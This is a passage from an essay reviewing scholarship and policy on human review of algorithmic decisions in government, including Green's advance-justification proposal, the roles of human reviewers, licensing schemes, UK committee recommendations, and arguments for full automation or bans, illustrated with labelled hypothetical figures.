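Green also expects the reversal to change who takes the blame. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, people argued about whether officers had investigated properly. If the police chief had been required to justify the software beforehand, people could have asked what evidence he had for adopting it. Green wouldn't excuse operators entirely, but he thinks their responsibility should depend on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

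Part of the proposal already appears in several of the policies Green surveyed. Canada's directive and the draft EU AI Act, for example, required some assessment of an algorithm before its use. None of these policies required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment, or made adoption depend on public input and approval.

### An invented example: choosing which claims to investigate

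In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency has 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and can investigate 500. A vendor offers a score that ranks claims by their likelihood of fraud. The agency compares three ways of choosing which 500 to investigate.

| Who chooses the claims | Frauds found | Frauds missed | Honest claimants investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators alone | 60 | 140 | 440 |
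| The score alone | 120 | 80 | 380 |
| Investigators with the score | 100 | 100 | 400 |

Choosing at random would find about 10 frauds, so all three methods are much better than chance. The agency could adopt the third method without collecting any of these figures if the mandate required only a human decision-maker.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to use a score would first check that no red line prohibited it. The agency would then have to state exactly which decision the score would inform. Picking files to check needs little discretion, but stopping a family's payments needs much more, and a score that is acceptable for the first purpose might not be for the second.

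Trustworthiness is harder to judge than the table suggests, because in practice nobody would know that there were 200 frauds. An agency's records show fraud only in claims that somebody investigated, so a score built from those records may reproduce investigators' old habits. To get a sound estimate, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of claims. It would also have to compare the score's errors across groups of claimants and open the formula to inspection.

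If the score passed, Green's table would point toward using it to select the files with little or no human involvement. If it failed, investigators would keep choosing the files and could use the score only if research showed a benefit.

In the experiment, investigators found 100 frauds with the score and 60 without it. Had they followed the score exactly, they would have found 20 more frauds and investigated 20 fewer honest people. The agency could truthfully report that the score helps its investigators, but it could not present them as a safeguard against the score's mistakes.

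On these totals, using the score alone is best for both the agency and honest claimants. But the totals aren't enough to decide the matter, because they don't show which 380 honest people the score selects. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,800 honest claimants are single parents. If investigators choose without regard to family status, about 45 of the 440 honest people they investigate will be single parents. If half of the 380 selected by the score are single parents, that number rises to 190. Honest single parents would then be about four times as likely to be investigated under the score, even though the risk for honest claimants as a whole is lower.

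Other facts could matter as much. An investigation might mean a phone call or months without money. The 120 frauds might be small overstatements of need, and the 60 might include an organized ring. The agency might do better to hire more investigators or simplify its forms. A trial can measure some of these things, but how many extra frauds caught would justify the burden on single parents is a political judgment, and Green's second stage would give the public a say in it.

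### Citron's earlier case for testing and public participation

Much of this predates Green's article, which cites two forerunners. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron examined benefits systems in Colorado, California and Texas in which software proposed a decision and an eligibility worker reviewed and finalized it. The systems still made serious errors. California's denied public health insurance to foster children, contrary to federal law, and an audit found that Texas's got food stamp eligibility wrong in four of six test cases. Citron concluded that, because workers tend to trust computers, these systems differed little from fully automated ones. Her evidence shows that reviewers let many errors through, but not how many they stopped.

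Some of the ideas in Green's table appear in Citron's earlier work. Citron thought automation was preferable where consistency mattered more than discretion, and more attractive where human bias was a bigger danger than automation bias. She opposed automating decisions in which people may raise circumstances the software couldn't anticipate.

She also wanted agencies to test their software on hypothetical cases with known correct answers before launch, during implementation and whenever policy changed. Colorado had introduced its system statewide after a pilot of only 20 days in a few counties. Under her proposal, review boards would let the public comment on the design and testing.

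Her tests, however, were mainly meant to check whether the code followed the law. A program that applied every rule correctly would pass, even if caseworkers then used its output badly. To address that problem, she proposed teaching hearing officers, who decide appeals, about automation bias and requiring them to explain in detail how they had relied on the computer. Green has less faith in such measures, so he adds experiments on the people who use the algorithm.

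Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, asked the more basic question of why agencies should have this power at all. In the standard American account, legislatures delegate decisions to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. An agency that hands its judgment to software it doesn't understand gives up the qualities that justified the delegation.

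Calo and Citron's leading example is Arkansas, which in 2016 began using an algorithm instead of nurses' assessments to decide how much home care disabled people needed. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems." Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked, and a federal court ordered the state to stop using it. Calo and Citron acknowledge that because cases like this come from litigation, the cases may be unusually bad or may be the few that came to light.

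Calo and Citron argue that agencies should acquire new tools "if and only if they enhance, rather than undermine" the case for letting agencies govern. This test differs from Green's. In the fraud example, a score that found 120 frauds but nobody at the agency could explain would do well in a trial but badly by their standard. They don't offer a precise way to apply it, and they admit the line between harmful automation and useful technology is hard to draw.

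### Licenses, and a 2026 plan for US states

A license is another way to require justification in advance. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) proposed in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that high-risk AI in both business and government should be presumed unlawful until a public authority approves it. Developers, vendors and users would have to prove that a system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability.

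Malgieri and Pasquale think that acting after a system is in use is often too late. Companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business, and a ban can hurt people who have come to depend on a product, as happened when Italy's privacy regulator blocked the companion chatbot Replika. They note that the GDPR doesn't require official permission before high-risk data processing. The draft AI Act did require an assessment before a system went on sale, but they call this a "timid" version of their idea, partly because providers didn't have to publish the justification.

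A license could also cover one use of a technique and not another. In one study, researchers found tremors in the mouse movements of people who later searched the web for information about Parkinson's disease. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a health care provider use such patterns for early diagnosis, but would likely forbid a company from using them to discriminate.

Green's proposal differs from licensing in who decides and what they review. A licensing authority would have technical staff, which most city councils lack, but it would be further from the people affected. The five licensing requirements don't include a test of how staff would use the system, so it could get a license and still fail when caseworkers use it.

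The closest recent relative of Green's plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a memo by Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch. They complain that state leaders tend to jump to how they will use AI before asking whether they should. They propose four steps:

1. Before buying anything, the agency works out with the communities affected what problem it is trying to solve, and listens to any solutions they prefer that don't involve AI.
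2. It publishes an impact assessment for public comment, covering the evidence that the system works, its likely harms, its cost and the alternatives.
3. It goes ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh" the potential harms, giving strong weight to the views of those affected.
4. It evaluates the system within two years and regularly after that, and stops using it if the benefits no longer substantially outweigh the harms.

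Ozer and Hirsch would also prohibit some uses outright, including facial surveillance, predictive policing and AI control over a person's liberty in criminal justice or immigration.

Their process starts earlier than Green's formal stages, which begin once an agency has an algorithm in mind. He does say in a footnote that the public should ideally help decide which applications are worth exploring. Their plan requires less on human review, since the assessment must consider whether meaningful oversight is feasible but they don't call for experiments to find out. The agency also applies the standard itself, after hearing from the public. The word "substantially" is imprecise, and in the fraud example it gives officials no formula for weighing 60 additional frauds found against 145 additional investigations of honest single parents.

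### Cost, delay and the flaws of human decisions

All these plans would require a lot of work from agencies. A small county seeking approval under Green's proposal would need two rounds of experiments, a report, a public process and continued monitoring. Citron argued that testing software is mostly a one-time expense and cheaper than discovering its defects one case at a time. Malgieri and Pasquale propose funding the regulator through license fees and starting with the largest companies and the most troubling uses.

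Counties could also share the cost of trials, but if practitioners' behavior depends on local details, as Green says, a good result in one office is limited evidence about the next. Restricting the process to high-stakes uses would save money too, but it would give agencies a reason to classify their tools as lower-stakes. When California required an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, the state's technology department reported none, although the Federation of American Scientists memo cites publicly known examples that looked worrying.

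Delay also harms people. In the invented example, for every 10,000 claims that investigators handle alone, they investigate 60 more honest people and miss 60 more frauds than if cases were selected by score. Citron acknowledged that notice-and-comment rulemaking had already fallen into disuse because of its cost and delay, and said it would be impossible to write a rule for every choice a programmer makes. Calo and Citron concede that when resources are short, greater efficiency means more people get served. A nearly perfect procedure that reached only a few people would leave others waiting.

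The most serious objection is that when an agency fails to justify an algorithm, its officials go on deciding as before, with whatever inconsistency or prejudice made the algorithm attractive. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't oblige anyone to keep the status quo, because agencies can consider other reforms and other ways to constrain officials' discretion. That is true, but his two stages don't require an agency to adopt any of them.

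The process does at least test human decisions when an agency proposes an algorithm, because a trial has to show that the algorithm improves on them. But the existing procedure stays in place if the result is unclear or if nobody pays for a trial. An agency that never proposes a score never has to find out that its investigators miss 140 out of 200 frauds. Lawmakers could correct this imbalance by requiring similar evidence for existing human procedures, though that would add to the cost.

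## The case for keeping the human requirement and making it specific

Green judges human review mostly by whether it makes decisions more accurate and fair. Many people also have other reasons for wanting an official to decide, and evidence that reviewers miss errors doesn't refute those reasons. Even where accuracy is the aim, lawmakers who learn that reviewers often fail could keep the human requirement, specify what a reviewer must do, and provide the resources to do it.

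### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose a welfare agency's software flags claimants who moved three times in a year, because people with that history have often received money they weren't owed. One of these claimants moved to escape a violent partner. The flag may be a reasonable guess, but it is based on what other people did. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, argued in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that individual justice requires assessing each case on its own merits, without generalizing from earlier ones. A statistical model can't do that, however accurate it becomes, because it works by generalizing from earlier cases. More data would allow the woman to be compared with a smaller group, but the assessment would still be based on other people's cases.

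People generalize too. A caseworker may believe a claimant because she resembles other truthful claimants he has met. But he can also decide during the conversation that a fact nobody thought to record should settle the matter, which a fixed formula doesn't allow. An agency that sends only some files to a caseworker, though, gives this kind of justice only to some claimants.

Dignity is harder to define. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) separate two versions of the argument. The strong version holds that letting software make an important decision about a person reduces that person to the data on file, while a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom they quote, called this view "neo-Luddite." The weaker version values the human for what they do, such as considering the person's circumstances or letting them contest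 the decision. This version is easier to check, because an agency can find out whether claimants had a chance to speak before it stopped their payments, whereas it cannot measure how much respect an official's signature conveyed.

That chance to speak matters partly because the person listening can notice that a question was badly framed. When software in Arkansas cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems," a nurse with authority over the result could have listened to him and seen that the form asked the wrong thing. But people have a claim to a hearing even if they lose. Crootof and colleagues treat the chance to tell one's own story as part of what makes a legal system legitimate, and people can do that only if they know what the other side is saying about them.

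Requiring a human decision-maker also gives people someone to hold responsible for the decision. A court can question a named official, and a superior can discipline one. Societies have long experience questioning decision-makers and finding faults in their reasoning, whereas an algorithm's failures can be difficult to identify afterward. Officials need more to fulfill this purpose than any other purpose of the human requirement, because holding them responsible is only fair if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the decision.

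### The MABA-MABA trap

*Humans in the Loop* criticizes lawmakers for adding a person to algorithmic systems without working out what the person is for or how the person and the machine will affect each other. It accepts Green's evidence that people placed in these systems often fail, and it does not defend today's mandates. It takes no position on which decisions people should hand to algorithms, and its coauthors admit in a footnote that they generally can't agree on one.

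They call this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after the "men are better at, machines are better at" lists that engineers once used to divide work between the two. Lawmakers fall into it when they try to fix an algorithm's weakness by adding a person with the matching strength. For example, algorithms are fast and consistent but handle unusual cases badly, while people are slow and inconsistent but flexible. Combining them ought to produce fast, consistent decisions with sensible exceptions, but it can just as easily produce slow decisions that human prejudice makes inconsistent, while the software moves too fast for anyone to consider exceptions.

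Automation changes the human's job, as Bainbridge warned. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realizing it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw that the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

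The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MIDAS to find fraud. The software flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, charged the recipients with fraud and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed.

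These figures support both sides. Human review may have prevented many false accusations, although the reviewed cases may have been easier to get right. But an agency that wrongly accuses more than four in ten people is poorly supervised. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination, but that alone could not guarantee a tolerable error rate.

### Nine roles for the human

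Crootof and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a reviewer has succeeded until someone defines the reviewer's role. They list nine possible roles, and one person might fill several at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adjust for circumstances or counter bias | A doctor revises a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them |
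| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | A pilot takes control from a failing autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A judge, and not software, passes the sentence |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A doctor makes the final decision after reading software's advice |
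| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody did something about the risk | An official ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | Keep a job | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

The three authors list reasons lawmakers might want a human in the loop, but they don't endorse all of them. Keeping a human as a "warm body" serves the worker, sometimes at the expense of the people the system affects. A "stand-in" may do nothing at all, and they suspect that many humans now in the loop are stand-ins.

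Human reviewers need different powers depending on their role. Reviewers who are meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. Those who are meant to give honest reasons must understand how the software reached its output, but they don't need authority to alter it. Those whose real purpose is to absorb blame only need to be present. A law that requires only "human involvement" can therefore be satisfied by an official with all of these powers or none of them.

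The roles can also conflict. Professionals who want to protect their jobs have an incentive to say they correct errors, and sometimes they do. But a better algorithm might improve accuracy more than a human reviewer would, and lawmakers won't consider that option if everyone calls job protection quality control.

### A reviewer who misses errors but explains decisions

A reviewer could fail to reduce software's mistakes and still do useful work. In a hypothetical benefits office, software recommends stopping payments to 100 claimants, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong. An officer reviews all 100 and reverses four of the wrong recommendations, but also four of the sound ones, so 16 people wrongly lose their payments and four wrongly keep them. The software alone would also have made 20 mistakes, so she has added nothing by the standard Green applies to human review.

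Suppose, however, that a week before the payments stop, she also phones each of the 92 people affected and tells them the specific fact behind the decision. One man learns that the office thinks he has a second job. He knows he doesn't, and he knows which former employer never closed his file. If ten of the 16 people who would be wrongly cut off spot an error like this and prove it within the week, the number of wrongful stops falls to six. The officer couldn't detect those ten errors herself, but her explanations allowed the people affected to find them.

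She has succeeded in the justificatory and interface roles, and the week's delay is a form of friction. Green objects to later human review because people must know they have a right to it and may have to wait for an answer without money. Her calls partly address this objection, but they don't help claimants who are too ill to respond or who have no documents.

The explanation has to give the actual reasons for the recommendation. If the software can't show which facts it relied on, the officer may supply a plausible reason of her own, and the man will waste his week disproving something that had no influence. Crootof and colleagues call this kind of explanation little more than an after-the-fact rationalization. They cite French administrative law as an example of a rule that expects the official to understand and explain how the algorithm reached its recommendation.

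Success in one role also doesn't carry over to the others. If the officer has only a few minutes for each file, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the six remaining errors. Scholars of automation call a person who is blamed for outcomes they couldn't control a "liability sponge." An honest mandate for this office would require the officer to explain decisions and record objections, and would make someone else responsible for finding errors, perhaps by checking a random sample of files in depth.

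### Regulating the whole system

Crootof and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want lawmakers to state the human's role, consider the setting, and regulate the person and machine together. If lawmakers are reluctant to choose a role, they can require the organization that builds or uses the system to declare one. An organization that defends its choice well might face lighter scrutiny, while one that refuses to declare a role could face a fine or a presumption of bad faith in court.

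Which human roles are worthwhile depends on the setting. Protecting dignity is no reason to have a human decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile, and software that predicts sewer repairs raises few questions of respect. In sentencing, the value of having a judge explain the decision might justify giving judges a central role even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better, which the authors consider an immense "if." A reviewer's place in an organization matters too. An expert with authority and whistleblower protection can object to a bad recommendation more easily than a junior clerk whose managers like the software's results.

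The authors take their models of regulation from railroads, nuclear power and medical devices, where American law already draws on human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Failures in these industries can injure or kill, and expert agencies regulate them closely at considerable cost. Failures are also harder to detect in welfare offices. A train crash is obvious and somebody investigates it, but a wrongly refused benefit may look exactly like a correct refusal to everyone except the claimant, so a welfare regulator would have to go looking for failures.

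Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, including people outside the exchange between reviewer and machine. On this view, better screens and warnings would not be enough if the people who shape a system and those it affects cannot work together to prevent harm.

### What an effective reviewer needs

If the overseer's role is to reduce the risk of harm, a mandate can also specify the conditions for doing so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) lists four: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

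An officer in the benefits office has causal power if she can stop a payment cut before it takes effect. She has access to knowledge if she can see the evidence and understands what the software may have missed. She has self-control if she can act on her own judgment, which exhaustion or pressure could prevent. She has fitting intentions if she is trying to prevent harm. An officer who approves everything to meet a quota lacks fitting intentions, however well informed she is.

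Sterz and colleagues connect these conditions to blame by arguing that an overseer is effective exactly when they are morally responsible for what happens and have fitting intentions. By this definition, an agency that withholds the necessary power or information from its staff can't fairly blame them for failing as overseers, so the definition accounts for Green's worry about scapegoats.

The conditions have limited use as a checklist, because a manager can confirm that an officer has the authority to override the software but can't tell from a job description whether she will recognize a wrong recommendation. Someone affected by automation bias may have the right file open and still overlook the decisive page. If that counts as lacking suitable access to knowledge, the agency can discover the problem only by testing what its officers do. Defenders of human oversight would then be asking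 for something close to the evidence Green demands.

Regulators have begun to adopt a similar attitude. In a 2025 paper, the European Data Protection Supervisor treats effective oversight as something organizations must design for. The paper creates no new duty, but the EU institutions it addresses have reason to take their own supervisor seriously.

The most developed recent attempt to define successful oversight is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from 20 researchers in fields including psychology, law and computer science. The framework measures oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguishes three levels of achievement. The least demanding is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next is error detection, in which people spot bad outputs and decide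 whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, in which people rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, so that the combination can do better than either could alone.

Agencies can easily blur these levels. In the invented fraud trial, the score helped the investigators, but the combination fell short of synergy because the score alone did better. The investigators might still be a good backup if the software failed.

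Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects an individual output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people look at results in bulk and can retrain the software or redesign the work around it. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. A caseworker who sees 30 files a week will probably never notice that the software flags single parents four times as often as others, but an analyst who sees 10,000 files might notice within a month. This division answers part of Green's criticism, because one person looking at one case no longer has to find every kind of fault.

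The framework, citing Green, acknowledges that effective oversight may be beyond human ability in some situations. It also warns that a poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

### The UK committee's combined approach

The United Kingdom now allows most solely automated decisions by default, with safeguards. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for stricter rules in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its inquiry received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee was concerned that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and that developers can pass liability to less powerful organizations that use their products.

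The Joint Committee on Human Rights says the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not sufficient" to count as meaningful involvement, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the statement that accompanied the report. It wants Parliament to strengthen the UK's version of the GDPR accordingly. Crick (2026) explains the committee's reasoning in *Human rights in the loop*. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output.

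Independence in that sense is a demanding standard, because an official may have full legal authority to disagree with a risk score and still be influenced by it in everything she reads afterward. Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have real permission and power to act in the time available. He also thinks regulators should treat the person affected as part of the system they examine, and that this person should have notice, reasons and an effective way to complain.

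The committee wanted both better human review and justification in advance. It recommended that high-risk systems need approval before anyone provides or uses them, and that some uses be illegal altogether. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that organizations would also have to disclose significant uses of AI and give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of the purpose. Under these rules, a reviewer would be one safeguard among several, so anything the reviewer missed would do less damage.

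None of this is law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. The group gave evidence to the inquiry and is pressing the government to act.

### Green's likely reply

Green's article predates *Humans in the Loop*, so it does not address the nine roles. But Crootof and colleagues themselves note that his argument about legitimation applies whatever role lawmakers have in mind. That argument, together with his claim that even perfect review can make an unjust system harder to oppose, suggests how he would respond.

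He would probably say that roles unrelated to accuracy do the most to make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The officer in the benefits office is courteous, explains every decision and listens to objections, and her agency can feature her in its publicity. If the software's recommendations are biased, her good work may lead claimants and journalists to trust a process they ought to attack. Crootof and colleagues offer some support for this worry, citing a 2021 study in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate when AI was more involved. They observe that a human might therefore make a decision appear more legitimate whether or not the reasons given are accurate.

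Defenders have a good answer, which is that Green's argument depends largely on the reviewer's role being vague. An agency can present a reviewer as a check on errors only while the job is undefined. If the law states that the reviewer explains decisions and hears objections, legislators can see that it has assigned nobody to catch the software's mistakes, and they can ask who will. However, this depends on people noticing the specifics. Legislators might read the definition, but a member of the public who hears that "a human makes the final decision" may be just as reassured as before.

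Green could also point out that describing the reviewer's job precisely doesn't show that the algorithm should be used. He would have the agency settle that question first. Defenders of the human requirement can agree, and the UK committee does, since it also wants prior approval.

The remaining disagreement is partly about values, which experiments on reviewers' accuracy cannot settle. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide alone, or nearly alone, when a decision needs little discretion. Suppose software that calculates a benefit from age and income wrongly stops payments to two families in every 1,000, and adding an official raises the number to five. Someone who cares only about errors would remove the official, but someone who believes the state should never cut off a family's income without a person hearing them first might accept the three extra mistakes or look for a way to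 separate the hearing from the calculation.

Green and defenders of mandates also differ about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green presumes that human review is ineffective and would bar an agency from using a high-stakes algorithm until it had justified doing so. A defender of mandates could keep the existing requirement, define it better and improve it with experience, arguing that a mediocre reviewer is better than none. That position is reasonable if the agency would use the algorithm anyway. But if the agency could be made to wait, letting it learn by using the algorithm would harm the claimants whose payments it wrongly stopped in the meantime.

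## The case for full automation and the case for refusing some algorithms

Green and the defenders of human review would both allow people and algorithms to make some decisions together, but other scholars think that combination is often a mistake. Some argue that where an algorithm decides better than officials, requiring human involvement harms the people the rule is meant to protect. Others argue that governments should refuse to use certain algorithms because neither careful review nor greater accuracy would make them acceptable.

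### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes, after residents objected to it. The people who then chose where to look found defective pipes far less often. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) mentions Flint as one sign of a growing demand for human judgment. He also describes a case that supports the demand. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

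Huq accepts that Taylor was badly treated but denies that her case justifies a general right to human review. Such a right would also cover people the software correctly refused, and wealthier or better-informed people may be more likely to use it. In an essay for Psyche, he imagines well-off parents appealing low grades that their children deserved and persuading fallible reviewers to raise them.

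Human review can increase the number of errors even when the reviewer is usually right. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants for a benefit, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 200 who appeal, only 20 were wrongly refused. A reviewer who grants 12 of those 20 appeals and 18 of the other 180 decides 87 percent of the appeals correctly. But she corrects 12 errors and makes 18 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 106.

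Whether that is worse depends on how one weighs the errors. Wrongful refusals have fallen from 100 to 88, but 18 people now receive money they aren't entitled to. Huq objects that money paid in error could have gone to someone needier. Someone who thinks turning away a family in need is much worse than overpaying another would still want the appeal.

Huq's main historical example is federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules for calculating a sentence, no longer bound judges. The ruling sharply increased differences in sentencing between judges, almost doubling them in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. As Huq acknowledges, though, a disparity isn't necessarily unjustified, and deciding whether it is requires a view about what punishment is for.

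He is also unconvinced that a human decision-maker shows people more respect. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings, perhaps hurriedly and with some dislike, and might prefer an impersonal process. Both this view and the opposite one are guesses about how people feel.

Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision." Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people given a 30 percent risk have the predicted outcome. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that the system should not rely on flawed training data, should meet the industry's usual performance standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. Taylor could then complain that the background check was badly built, and the remedy would be to repair it for everyone. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better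 Decision* summarizes his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Like Green, Huq would rather examine the whole system than rely on someone checking its decisions one at a time. But the right he proposes offers little to a person when a good system makes a mistake in their case. He argues that an error alone doesn't prove a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts also accept that they will convict some innocent people. Those courts do hear appeals, however, and a family without housing may not be able to wait for an audit.

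### Lobel's duty to automate

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that people should have a right to demand AI, and institutions a duty to use it, when it outperforms human action. She adds that the law should sometimes forbid people to intervene. She finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on a human where the stakes are highest, since a worse decision-maker does the most harm there. She thinks lawmakers judge AI by its failures alone, when they should compare it with people on accuracy, access, explainability, traceability of errors, capacity to improve and legal liability.

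Aviation already has such a rule. Airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. For government, Lobel cites Colleen Chien's proposal to clear old criminal records automatically. Many people who qualify never apply, and automation would shift the work from them to the state. If the law specifies exactly which convictions qualify, requiring a human to decide on each record could simply make people wait longer.

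These examples work well because people agree on the goal and can tell whether the system achieved it. Lobel also says the evidence shows that tools like COMPAS reduce overall racial bias. That claim is much more contested, and it concerns a decision with no agreed measure of success. The child welfare study she cites found that algorithmic tools improved caseworkers' abilities, which supports giving caseworkers the tools but not removing the caseworkers.

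### Repeated errors and goals that are not predictions

A software defect can affect everyone who shares some feature, in every office at once, whereas a prejudiced caseworker harms only the people whose cases they handle. According to *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an algorithm that the Netherlands deployed in 2013 to detect welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many decisions relied on incorrect data that the parents could not challenge. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned over the scandal, to which strict benefit rules and the conduct of officials also contributed.

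An algorithm can cause this kind of harm even if it makes fewer mistakes overall than the staff it replaces. If 100 officials err independently, an applicant misjudged by one may do better with another, but a single program that handles every application will give her the same wrong answer each time. Huq replies that an agency can also correct a central error everywhere at once, but someone has to be looking for the error. In the Netherlands, a working appeal could have been one way to find it.

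Green also raises the difficulty that many official decisions aren't purely predictions. Past cases can't establish how likely a defendant must be to miss court before a judge is justified in jailing him. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. They also accept that humans often review algorithmic output badly, so their objection to automation doesn't depend on trusting human reviewers.

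Huq concedes much of this. He would keep machines out of decisions that have an ethical component, lack enough data, or lack a sound way to measure the outcome. Yet he considers the predictive parts of bail and sentencing suitable for machines, and an official can't easily separate those from the moral parts. The case for full automation is therefore strongest where a legislature has already settled the moral question, as with a benefit that depends only on age and income.

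### Seven recurring flaws in predictive systems

The Dutch case is one of many that Wang and colleagues cite in arguing against what they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to decide how to treat that person. The term covers COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, but not forecasts of where crimes will happen or software that applies fixed eligibility rules. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they compiled 47 possible examples and examined eight of them for seven flaws.

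A good prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could detain him, raise his bail or help him get there, and a risk score doesn't compare these options. The court's choice can also change the outcome, as in some research where higher bail made reoffending more likely.

Developers often can't measure what an agency cares about. Courts are concerned with crime, but their data record arrests, which also depend on whom the police watch. A health care tool from the company Optum used past costs to represent medical need, although someone who is very ill can have low costs because of poor access to care.

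An algorithm built on data from one place may be inaccurate in another. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) was built from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data. Its thresholds therefore led courts in those places to detain too many people.

Social outcomes are also hard to predict by any method. In one study, people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. A formula using two facts about each defendant was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which could draw on 137 facts.

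The fifth flaw concerns errors that fall unequally on different groups, and part of it is mathematical. In this invented example, a tool flags people as likely to be rearrested:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and later rearrested | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were flagged | 40% | 10% |

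Flags are equally reliable in both groups: 60 percent of flagged people are rearrested. The tool also flags 60 percent of the people in each group who are later rearrested. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. When groups have different rearrest rates, no imperfect tool can make flags equally reliable and also equalize the rates at which it wrongly flags people and misses future rearrests. Choosing what to equalize is a political decision, and officials who rely on their own predictions face the same constraint.

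The remaining flaws appear once a tool is in use. People need an explanation, access to their data and a real chance to appeal, but providing these uses up the savings that made automation attractive. None of the eight systems seemed to provide them adequately. People also adapt to the tool. Defendants assessed with COMPAS are asked whether they agree with statements such as one about beating people up to send a message, and they can easily guess which answer will help them.

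Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. They conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate unless their developers and users can justify them, and they supply 27 questions to be answered first. The evidence is concrete for six of the seven flaws in COMPAS, but only partial for every flaw in Velogica, a life insurance tool. Wang and colleagues drew the list of flaws from past controversies and chose the eight systems for their importance, so we can't tell from the study how often these problems occur in less prominent tools.

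They argue that these systems fail to meet the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their own developers advertise. A tool that met those standards could overcome the presumption. They also accept that low-stakes uses, such as travel advertising, need less justification.

### The case for banning police facial recognition

In *Against AI Half Measures* (*Florida Law Review*, January 2026), Hartzog, Richards and colleagues object to some systems for reasons that would still apply if the systems performed better. They also criticize four popular responses to AI: transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, voluntary ethical codes, and giving individuals control over their data. They think most of these are useful but give a false impression that lawmakers have done enough. Human review isn't one of the four, though Green makes the same complaint about it.

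They argue that accurate systems are "if anything, more dangerous," because powerful people will find them more attractive and can abuse them. The argument fits Green's example of police who use facial recognition to track people. Without the software, following one person takes several officers many hours, so police seldom do it. Cameras with facial recognition could track thousands of people with little labor and show who attended a protest or visited a clinic.

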